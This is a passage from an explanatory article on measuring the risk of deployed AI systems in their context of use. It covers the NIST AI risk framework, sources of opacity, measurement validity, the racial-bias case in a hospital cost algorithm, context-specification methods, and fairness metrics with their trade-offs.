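# Measuring the risk of deployed AI systems in context with fairness and explanation methods

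## Risk, context and opacity in deployed AI systems

Assessing the risk of a deployed AI system means estimating what harm it may do, how likely that harm is, and who would bear it. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to sort résumés, welfare agencies to pick claims for investigation, and hospitals to decide which patients get extra care. Developers usually test the models before release, on data and tasks they choose. But the same model can be fairly harmless in one setting and do serious damage in another, so a good test score is limited evidence that it will be safe in use. Assessors therefore need to measure a system where it operates. Much of this work relies on fairness metrics, which compare how a system treats different people, and explanation methods, which trace its outputs back to its inputs. Both are harder to use when assessors cannot inspect the system's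 inner workings or cannot understand them.

### Risk, models and deployed systems

The definition of risk used here comes from *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards and guidance. The framework defines risk as a composite of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. Consequences can be good or bad, though assessors focus mostly on the bad ones.

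The NIST framework gives no formula for combining the probability of harm with its severity, but the simplest way is to multiply them. If a system makes *n* decisions a year, each with probability *p* of an error that does harm *h* to the affected person, the expected harm per year is *n* × *p* × *h*. A known weakness of this method is that a tiny chance of a death and a steady stream of small annoyances can give the same product. NIST does not treat those alike. Where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it advises stopping development and deployment until the organisation can manage the risk.

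A *model* is a mathematical function, usually fitted to data, that turns inputs into outputs, such as a résumé into a score or a question into a paragraph. A model affects people only through the software, people, rules and workflow around it, and together these form a *deployed system*. The system's *context of use* consists of its users, the people it affects, the tasks, the resources and the organisational setting.

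Suppose a vendor sells the same résumé ranker to two firms. Each firm gets 1,000 applications a year, 200 of them from qualified people. The ranker scores 20 of those 200 too low, mostly because they have gaps in their work history. In the first firm, recruiters read every application and treat the score as advice. They spot 15 of the 20 mistakes, so five qualified applicants lose an interview. In the second firm, the software rejects everyone below a cut-off without anyone reading their applications, so all 20 lose an interview. A qualified applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected is therefore 2.5% in the first firm and 10% in the second, even though the model and its accuracy are the same in both.

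A rejection also does more harm if the second firm is the main employer in its town than if it is in a city full of similar jobs. The first firm's lower risk can rise without any change to the software. If its recruiters get busy and read only the fifty highest-ranked applications, the system's advice effectively becomes a filter. Neither firm's figure means much without knowing how its recruiters did before they had the system. If the second firm's recruiters used to overlook 30 qualified applicants a year, the filter reduces the total, although the errors may now affect different people. NIST lists this need for a human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, because people and AI systems perform the same task differently.

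Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, cite earlier work showing that identical algorithms can produce different organisational outcomes in different settings. They add that technical detail still matters, since a system's design limits what anyone can do with it. A finding about a rule-based benefits calculator may not hold for a language model, even if both are called AI.

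NIST observes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, while the organisations that deploy it may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The people most exposed to those risks may neither build nor deploy the system. Job applicants, for example, do not use the system that ranks them. NIST's *Map*, a page of the online playbook that accompanies the framework, therefore tells organisations to establish early whether an application will support human decisions or replace them.

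### What fairness assessment and explanation methods are for

Fairness assessment examines how a system's decisions and errors affect different people. An assessor can pick a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or race on which law or ethics restricts differential treatment, and compare rejection or error rates between groups. The assessor can also compare individuals who are alike in every respect that ought to matter. For the résumé ranker, the comparison would show whether the 20 underrated applicants are mostly women returning from parental leave. NIST distinguishes systemic, statistical and human-cognitive bias, and stresses that each can arise without any intent to discriminate. A ranker trained on past hiring decisions inherits any systemic bias in them. It may also have a statistical bias because it saw too few career-changers to judge them well. A recruiter who treats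 a score of 55 as a fact about the applicant adds a human-cognitive bias, which no test of the model alone will find. A system can also be unfair even when its predictions are balanced across demographic groups, and NIST gives the example of one that people with disabilities cannot use.

Explanation methods are used to find out what accounts for a particular output. An explanation of a low score might give each line of the résumé a share of the credit or blame, or name the smallest change that would have lifted the applicant over the cut-off. NIST distinguishes between transparency, which covers what happened in a system, explainability, which covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability, which covers why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. Assessors want explanations because a fairness metric can show a gap between groups without showing its cause. NIST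 assumes that *perceptions* of negative risk stem from an inability to make sense of outputs, but an explanation can improve perceptions without changing the risk, and a plausible but wrong explanation may well increase it. Assessors need to check separately whether an explanation matches what the model computes.

### Three sources of opacity

An *opaque system* is one whose workings an assessor cannot inspect, or can inspect but not understand. In a 2016 article in *Big Data & Society*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people often confuse and that call for different remedies.

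*Secrecy* is deliberate. A company withholds its code to protect it from competitors, or an agency hides its fraud criteria so that fraudsters cannot work around them. Either may also want to avoid scrutiny. The remedy is disclosure, which does not have to be public. A vendor can show its files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

*Lack of expertise* makes a system opaque to people without the specialist training to read code and statistical models. A rejected applicant who received the ranker's full source code would probably understand the decision no better. Disclosure helps only if someone with that training reads the material and explains it in plain words. The remedy is education or hiring people with the right skills, and either one requires disclosure first.

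*Complexity* can make a system opaque even to experts. A ranker that adds up twelve weighted items can be written out on a page, but when a ranker passes a résumé through billions of learned numbers, no single number contains the reason for a rejection. Burrell attributed this opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason. Disclosure cannot remove it, because the engineers who built the model already have everything that could be disclosed and may still be unable to say why one applicant scored 55 and another 65. Access to the weights and training data is still useful because it allows tests that are impossible without it, but those tests are research and their results need interpreting.

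In practice, these sources of opacity occur together. A firm that screens applicants with a commercial language model may face a vendor that withholds the weights, a personnel department that could not read them, and a network that the vendor's own staff only partly understand. Releasing the weights would expose the other two problems but not solve them. NIST attributes what it calls inscrutability to limited explainability, missing transparency or documentation, and inherent uncertainty in the system. This list overlaps only partly with Burrell's and omits the reader's lack of training.

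Complexity is a problem in rule-based systems as well as machine learning. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can exceed what a person can hold in mind. More importantly for fairness, they note that even a fully legible rule can discriminate. Their example is a benefits rule that rejects anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. It may disadvantage women who took maternity leave, because the harm comes from how the rule interacts with people's circumstances. Reading the rules therefore cannot replace measuring the outcomes. Opacity makes it difficult to find out whether a system is harmful, but does not prove that it is.

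### The framework's Measure function

NIST organises its framework into four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, *Map* establishes the context and its risks, *Measure* assesses those risks, and *Manage* decides what to do about them. Measure consists of 22 numbered outcomes that an organisation should be able to show. Six directly concern context, fairness, explanation and the limits of measurement. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the résumé ranker.

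| Outcome | What the organisation does | Applied to the résumé ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Starts with the most significant risks, and documents those it will not or cannot measure | Records that nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have done in the job |
| 2.3 | Demonstrates performance under conditions similar to the deployment setting | Tests the ranker on the firm's own applicants, with the firm's own cut-off |
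| 2.9 | Explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context | Finds out what lowers a score, and what recruiters think a score of 55 means |
| 2.11 | Evaluates fairness and bias, and documents the results | Compares wrongful rejections among qualified men and women |
| 3.2 | Considers how to track risks that available techniques or metrics cannot yet assess well | Logs complaints and rejections that recruiters later reverse |
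| 4.1 | Connects its measurement approach to the deployment context, consulting domain experts and users | Asks recruiters whether they read low-scoring applications at all |

Outcomes 2.3 and 4.1 are similar but catch different failures. A firm could test the ranker on its own applicants, as 2.3 recommends, and still measure the wrong thing because it never learned that its recruiters stop reading after the fiftieth name. NIST's *Measure*, the playbook page for this function, advises organisations to assess how well measurements from one context apply to another. It also warns that current systems transfer poorly outside the environment they were trained in, which makes local evaluation necessary, and that a good average across test cases can hide a cluster of serious failures. In the résumé example, a ranker that judges 180 of 200 qualified applicants correctly has a good average, but the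 20 it misjudges may come mostly from one group.

The duty in 1.1 to document gaps is easy to overlook, but it may be the most useful item for opaque systems. Without it, readers cannot tell whether an organisation left a risk out of its report or examined the risk and found nothing. NIST's playbook recommends justifying each omission and recording the metrics that the organisation considered and dropped. NIST states that an inability to measure a risk implies neither that the risk is high nor that it is low. Under the playbook, however, an organisation may consider not deploying a system if mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult.

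The framework is voluntary, so any legal duty to assess a system has to come from elsewhere. It doesn't specify a fairness metric or threshold, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. The second firm could satisfy outcome 2.11 by measuring a large gap between men and women and writing it down. NIST concedes that there is no consensus on robust measurement methods, and that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed. Its later ARIA pilot attempts a fuller measurement procedure. In the 2023 text, NIST also left for future work the question of whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy. The Measure function is best read as a list of questions to answer in an assessment, without the methods for answering them.

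### Present status and name

Version 1.0, released on 26 January 2023, is still the current text, and NIST is revising it, according to the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST originally planned a formal review no later than 2028. NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt with a notice about the revision, says that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction clearly affects the part of Govern on workforce diversity. Its effect on fairness measurement is harder to predict, because Outcome 2.11 contains none of the listed terms but the framework's chapter on fairness defines fairness partly through equity.

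An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), also changed the official vocabulary around the framework. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, and that some of them still write "AI". NIST has adopted the term in new documents, including a November draft on evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In these documents, "superintelligence" covers what NIST used to call AI, including résumé rankers, although elsewhere it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the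 day after the order, still lists the framework as the AI Risk Management Framework.

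## Turning a deployment's context into things that can be measured

NIST's outcome 4.1 calls for organisations to connect their measurements to the deployment context, but doesn't specify how. This is difficult because people rarely describe their worries in terms that can be measured. For example, a recruiter may fear that colleagues have stopped using their own judgement since the office started using a résumé ranker. To check this, someone has to decide what a loss of judgement would mean in that office, which behaviour would reveal it and how to record that behaviour.

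Social scientists have long had the same problem measuring ideas like intelligence and democracy, and assessors of AI have borrowed their vocabulary. A *construct* is the abstract property assessors want to measure, and an *operationalisation* is the observable quantity they use to represent it. For the recruiter's worry, the construct might be over-reliance, an indicator might be how often recruiters depart from the ranker's order, and the observations would be the departures they log in a month. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argued that many of the harms discussed in the literature on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. Developers who treat the two as the same have no reason to look for a mismatch.

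### From a concern to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) criticizes machine-learning researchers for often jumping straight from a vague idea to a test. It proposes a four-level framework adapted from political science. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to a chatbot that may produce text demeaning to social groups.

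The *background concept* is everything people might mean by "demeaning". Assessors narrow it to a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition based on things they can observe. Here they might pick groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The next level is the *measurement instruments*, for example guidelines for human annotators and a rule for adding up their counts. Assessors apply the instruments to a sample of the chatbot's outputs to get the *measurements*. An output's score is *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … over all the patterns, where *n*ₖ is the number of times pattern *k* occurs in the output. Using this sum involves a judgement, because it gives every pattern the same weight.

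The main benefit of writing the definition down separately is that people who cannot read code can argue with it. A disabled reader might object that the list omits a familiar pattern, calling disabled people "inspirational". That reader could not do so if the definition existed only inside a classifier. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, as examples of what happens without a detailed written definition. Both relied on crowdworkers who were given only a high-level definition. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may well have decided differently from one another.

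### Reliability and validity

A measurement can go wrong even for something as simple as height. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as the true height plus an error:

*ĥ* = *h* + *ε*

If the errors are random and centred on zero, averaging many readings brings the result close to the true height *h*. But on dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often and by larger amounts than women do. Averaging those self-reports does not remove the error, because it is mostly in one direction and depends on gender.

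*Reliability* means getting similar readings when what is being measured has not changed. Some American school districts scored teachers on changes in their pupils' test results, and one experienced New York teacher got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so assessors also need *validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture and supports the way people use it.

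*Content validity* concerns whether the operationalisation covers the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. Income alone is an inadequate measure of socioeconomic status, since an artist with a large inheritance and few sales would be classed as poor. *Criterion validity* concerns whether the measurement correlates as expected with an outside outcome. (Jacobs and Wallach mention this term only in passing, but their "predictive validity" is close to it.) If a résumé score measures suitability, high scorers should do better in the job than low scorers, although a firm that never hires low scorers cannot check this. *Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the measurement. School districts used the teacher scores to decide who kept their jobs, which encouraged teachers to "teach to the test" and made the scores a worse measure of good teaching.

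Each of these is a matter of degree. Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say exactly how much validity is enough, only that high-stakes uses demand more evidence. They also hold that assessors must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Checking a classifier against a labelled dataset covers only a small part of this, because the labels may themselves operationalise the concept badly. Many developers nevertheless regard that check as sufficient.

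### When spending stood for medical need

The best-known failure of this kind comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need for care, and many used future medical spending to measure need.

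In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew what its developers had trained it to predict, and could look up what happened to the patients afterwards. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total spending in the coming year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

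The algorithm forecast spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But it was a poor measure of need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, and their diabetes, blood pressure and kidney function were worse too. This happened because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of medicine and discrimination by doctors. Whichever causes are responsible, the error disadvantages one group, as in the dating-website problem, so a more accurate forecast of spending would not remove it.

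To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to an algorithm in advance, so 46.5% is a benchmark rather than a forecast of what better software would achieve. A second experiment gives better evidence of what software could achieve. The team trained new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The patients selected by the illness model accounted for a modestly smaller share of all spending,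 12.1% compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model.

In this deployed system, doctors had the final say over many patients, but their review did little to correct for the flawed operationalisation behind the scores. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have given 26.9%.

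According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted illness, which cut the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would not have caught the problem beforehand, because it would have accepted cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. It holds that the real objection to cost is ethical, whereas Jacobs and Wallach treat the case as a textbook failure of validity. Cost passes if assessors compare the scores with later spending, but not if they compare them with health. Even a comparison with health could miss the fault in a pooled sample, because sicker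 people generally do cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. The standard tests are therefore good enough if someone has already specified that the construct is need and that access to care differs by race.

Software can help with part of this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes AEquity, a method that could identify the least biased of three candidate outcomes for this same problem using 1,024 patient records, though a person still had to include chronic illness among the candidates.

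### Context specification

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for drawing up such lists before anyone chooses a metric. In the first step, *inputs*, the team records who has a stake in the system, what the system is for, how people might use it in unplanned ways, and what constraints, habits and regulations surround it. The team also gathers any existing documents and logs.

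*Elicitation* then identifies what matters to the people involved, through interviews, workshops, surveys and document review. A language model can summarise written policies and job descriptions, but time pressure and informal workarounds are usually undocumented, so finding out about them generally means talking to staff. Holmes and colleagues allow a language model as a light substitute when access to people is limited. This is risky because it reduces the effort spent on gathering the knowledge that is hardest to get.

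During *systematisation*, the team groups and filters the answers and turns them into named constructs, worded precisely and neutrally enough that different readers understand them the same way. During *preliminary operationalisation*, the team connects each construct to things one could observe by describing a linking mechanism, which is a plausible path from what the system does, through what people do with it, to an outcome. In hiring, for example, a ranking may influence recruiters through its scores and by determining which applications they see first, before they get tired.

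The resulting document, called the *Context Brief*, sets out the stakeholders, workflow, constraints, mechanisms and open questions, and maps each concern to a construct and candidate indicators. It also marks which questions assessors can answer *in silico*, by running tests on a computer, and which they must answer *in situ*, by watching the system in use. The brief does not set final metrics or pass marks.

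### A hiring tool for a rail operator

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented case. A publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees recruits Rail Operations Controllers across 20 regions. The company gets many applications and has little time to review them, and the posts are critical to safety. An outside vendor's tool ranks the applicants, and a chatbot answers human resources staff's questions about them. The table's first two columns give the example's questions, slightly shortened, and its constructs. The other columns show how an assessor might continue. The indicators for over-reliance come from the sample brief, and the rest are illustrations.

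| Stakeholder's question | Construct | Possible indicator | What model outputs can show | What needs observation on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tool creating rework or saving time? | Productivity | Staff hours per shortlist, corrections included | How often chatbot summaries contain mistakes | Time that staff spend checking and redoing work |
| Are employees over-relying on it and losing critical skills? | Over-reliance | Frequency and direction of overrides; whether staff read the summary or the application first | How often, and for whom, the ranking is wrong | Whether staff notice the wrong rankings |
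| Is it shifting liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Who has to answer for a bad shortlist | Almost nothing | Complaint files, job descriptions, interviews |
| Who benefits, and who absorbs new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for different groups | Differences in scores between groups | Who gets an interview and a job |

On over-reliance, the sample brief notes an emerging habit of trusting the top-ranked candidates by default and suggests recording how often staff override the tool. Suppose they review 200 rankings in a month and override 10. This 5% override rate seems low, and could mean that the staff are complacent or that the tool is good.

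To tell these apart, the company could ask experienced controllers to judge the same 200 applications without seeing the rankings. Suppose the staff had overridden 9 of the rankings that the controllers find wrong. If the controllers find 12 wrong in total, the staff accepted 25% of the tool's errors. If they find 60, the staff accepted 85%. The override rate is 5% in both cases, so the share of errors accepted is a better measure of over-reliance. However, it is more expensive to obtain and depends on how good the controllers' own judgement is.

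The direction of the overrides also matters. If staff mostly move men up the list, the human check adds a bias of its own. The stakeholder's question also contains a second construct, the loss of skills, which a single month's figures cannot measure. To measure this, the company would have to test how well its staff shortlist without the tool, then repeat the test a year later.

According to the brief, the tool's selection criteria may also not match the skills needed to manage disruptions on the railway, which would be a failure of content validity. Assessors could test much of this on the tool alone by submitting applications that differ only in experience of handling disruptions and comparing the scores, though this would not show what a tired recruiter reads first.

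### CIRCLE and FRAME

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) sets out a six-stage process that begins with context specification. The letters stand for Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. After the Context Brief, evaluators plan the tests, run them with real users, analyse the results, explain them to the people who must decide, and keep monitoring the system. Each stage produces a document that the next stage uses, so a reader should be able to trace any final figure back to someone's original concern.

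Schwartz and colleagues use a classroom chatbot as their running example, and the construct is again over-reliance. The indicator is how often a teacher checks AI-generated quizzes against the required learning outcomes. They expect the process to improve criterion validity by tying test measures to real outcomes, and consequential validity by tracking benefits and harms over time. They concede that it is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many individual teams may be unable to do it.

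The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), hosted by Virginia State University, plans to share that cost. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of remote participants would work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, while scripted chatbot sessions cover the same tasks. Differences between the two would show what scripted tests miss. A "metrics hub" would then turn the records into indicators that organisations can compare, such as how often people redo work or abandon the tool. Sponsors pay for trials, but the university's policies, not the sponsors' preferences, are supposed to govern methods and publication.

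Schwartz and Waters class this as in situ evaluation, which is a loose use of the term. FRAME recreates organisations' workflows with proxy tasks and recruits suitable participants, such as nurses or civil servants, instead of drawing on the organisations' internal data. This protects privacy and makes trials repeatable. But a panel member at home would not necessarily pick up the rail company's habit of trusting the top of the list, or feel the pressure that produced it. The sandbox is between a laboratory and a workplace, and its results would need checking against at least a few real sites.

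### From indicators to harms

Context specification starts with people's concerns and looks for ways to measure them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting with existing measures and considering which harms each one could signal. The review found 791 measures in 257 papers, mostly published between 2017 and 2023, and placed each in a chain borrowed from safety engineering. In this chain, a measure quantifies an *attribute* of a system component, and a *criterion* defines which values are acceptable. When the attribute falls outside those values, the system is in a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm. A *harm* is something bad that a person actually experiences.

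For the rail company, the component is the interaction between recruiters and the tool, and the attribute is how recruiters respond to wrong rankings. The measure is the share of wrong rankings they accept, and a criterion might be that this share stays below 30%. A share of 85% would indicate the hazard of undue influence, and the harm would be a good candidate missing out on an interview.

Current practice covers parts of this chain poorly. Of the measures Rismani and colleagues reviewed, about 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, and only 25% how users interact with the output (a measure could fall into more than one category). Only 26.9% came with an explicit criterion. The review found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. It predates much of the recent work on language models, so the proportions have probably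 changed. Its categories also show what the Context Brief lacks, since the brief supplies constructs and indicators but leaves the criterion for later. Without a criterion, the rail company could measure an 85% acceptance rate for errors and have no agreed reason to act.

### Does it lead to better decisions?

The choice of which stakeholders to consult affects what gets measured. The rail example lists candidates among the affected groups, but the stakeholder line of its sample brief includes only HR screeners, a hiring manager and an operations representative. A rejected candidate might well have asked how to challenge a ranking, and none of the four constructs clearly covers that. In the case of the hospital algorithm, one aim of the care programmes was to reduce costs, so a consultation limited to insurers and hospital managers could easily have endorsed spending as the right target.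 Patients, or doctors in poorer districts, would have been more likely to mention people who need care and do not get it. Even if every group is consulted, stakeholders may want incompatible things, and the procedure has no rule for deciding whose concerns are kept after filtering. Holmes and colleagues accept that office politics can limit what people will say and what the team writes down.

Local definitions are also hard to compare. Over-reliance means unchecked quizzes in the classroom and uncorrected rankings at the rail company, so a rate of 40% in one and 20% in the other would not show which has the bigger problem. Wallach and colleagues explain that when two instruments rest on different systematised concepts, a difference in their results may come from the definitions, the instruments or both. CIRCLE and FRAME propose shared libraries of constructs to make results easier to compare.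 However, the more standard the constructs become, the less they depend on local consultation. The rail example already shows signs of this, because its four questions, which are said to come from stakeholders, appear almost word for word in the FRAME paper as generic questions that decision-makers ask. The questions are sensible, but nothing in the example suggests that talking to people at a railway would change them.

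The papers on context specification, CIRCLE and FRAME also report no trial. Holmes and colleagues say that their case is hypothetical and that future work should apply the method in real deployments, where documents are often incomplete and staff may lack the skills to run it. The experiments by Obermeyer and colleagues are strong evidence that changing an operationalisation can change who gets help. But those researchers found the better target by analysing outcome data, not by consulting stakeholders, so their results support the aim of context specification more than the procedure. A fair test would take similar deployments, prepare a Context Brief for half of them at random, and compare how many of the problems that later came up had been anticipated in each half, and how much staff time each half needed.

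## Measuring differences between groups

In the rail company example, one indicator of fairness was how often each group reached the shortlist. There are many others, and Rismani and colleagues classed 46% of the measures in their review as fairness measures. The most common ones combine the same four counts in different ways, yet they can give conflicting results for the same system. Unless the outcome being predicted is equally common in both groups, any system that makes mistakes will fail at least one of these measures.

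### The main metrics

Suppose a firm's screener processes 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 300, so the *base rate*, *p*, is 50% in A and 30% in B. The screener accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted (true positives, TP) | 400 | 240 |
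| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified but accepted (false positives, FP) | 100 | 140 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 560 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the screener accepts:

selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

The selection rate is 50% for group A and 38% for group B. *Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. The *disparate impact ratio* divides the lowest selection rate by the highest, which here gives 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. An assessor can apply both measures without knowing who is qualified.

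The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants who get in, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants who do:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined *equalised odds*, which requires the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) to be the same in every group. The screener meets this requirement because its rates are 80% and 20% in each group. A perfectly accurate system always meets it, but a system that is accurate only for the majority group does not. Some writers use the *false negative rate* (FNR), which is 1 − TPR, in place of the TPR.

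*Precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

*Predictive parity* requires equal precision across groups. The screener fails because its precision is 80% for A and 63% for B. Managers who only meet the people they hire would notice that recruits from B are unqualified more often.

*Calibration* applies to systems that give a score *s* instead of a yes or no. It requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups:

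P(qualified | score = *s*, group A) = P(qualified | score = *s*, group B), for every *s*

A stricter version also requires the scores to be true probabilities, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the firm sets a cut-off. Suppose the firm accepts 400 people from each group, all with scores of 0.6 or 0.9. If 300 of those from A score 0.9 and 300 of those from B score 0.6, precision is 82.5% for A and 67.5% for B.

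Assessors also have to choose whether to measure only the model's output or also the decisions people make using it. Of the fairness measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed, 87.5% assess the model or its output. If recruiters can overrule a model's score, an assessor who wants to know about harm to applicants should also calculate the same metrics for interviews and job offers.

### Changing only the protected attribute

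Group metrics can hide unfairness to individuals. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. Applying it requires a measure of how similar two people are, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about fairness. The simplest version gets around this by comparing each person with a copy who differs only in the protected attribute. If *f*(*x*, *a*) is the decision about someone with protected attribute *a* and other details *x*, and *a*′ is the changed attribute, then:

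individual unfairness = share of people for whom *f*(*x*, *a*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *a*′)

Suppose that changing the sex listed on 1,000 applications reverses 60 decisions, a rate of 6%. If 30 of those applicants were rejected because they were women and the other 30 because they were men, men and women could still have identical selection rates.

Researchers usually change the name in experiments with résumés. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) revisits a 2024 experiment that added 80 names signaling Black men, Black women, white men or white women to otherwise anonymous résumés, then had language models rank the résumés. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and Black names in 8.6%. Because the résumés were otherwise the same, differences in qualifications cannot explain this result. But a name can also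 signal social class or age, so the experiment doesn't isolate race perfectly.

The test also misses proxies, such as employment gaps that stand in for motherhood. If a ranker never sees an applicant's sex, changing it does not affect the ranking, so the measured unfairness is zero. A measure called sAUC, which Wilson and colleagues describe, can detect possible proxies. The assessor trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from the hiring system's inputs. A result of 0.5 means the guesses are no better than chance, and higher values mean the inputs contain information about the attribute. sAUC does not show whether the hiring system uses that information.

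### Why the metrics conflict

The screener has equal error rates but unequal precision, and the reason is arithmetic. In a group of *N* applicants, *p* × TPR × *N* are true positives and (1 − *p*) × FPR × *N* are false positives. Precision is therefore:

PPV = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Rearranging gives:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For B to match A's precision of 80% while keeping its true positive rate of 80%, its false positive rate must be 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 8.6%. The screener would then accept 60 unqualified applicants from B instead of 140, and unqualified applicants from A would be more than twice as likely to be accepted as those from B. If the screener still accepted the 140 unqualified applicants from B, precision would reach only 68% even if it also accepted all 300 qualified ones.

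The table compares the original screener with two adjusted versions. Group A's results stay the same throughout, and so does B's true positive rate.

| Result for group B | Original screener | Precision matched to A | Selection rate matched to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 140 of 700 | 60 of 700 | 260 of 700 |
| False positive rate (A: 20%) | 20% | 8.6% | 37.1% |
| Precision (A: 80%) | 63% | 80% | 48% |
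| Disparate impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Each correction makes another measure worse. Equalizing precision between the groups lowers the disparate impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.60, and equalizing selection rates means that fewer than half of the accepted applicants from group B are qualified.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that a system with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates unless the groups have equal base rates or the system is perfect. A perfect system has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

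Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, a system cannot meet all three of these conditions: calibration within each group (in the stricter sense), equal average scores for qualified people in both groups, and equal average scores for unqualified people in both groups.

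The example shows why. Let *m*₁ be the average score of qualified applicants and *m*₀ that of unqualified ones, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so:

0.5*m*₁ + 0.5*m*₀ = 0.5 for A

0.3*m*₁ + 0.7*m*₀ = 0.3 for B

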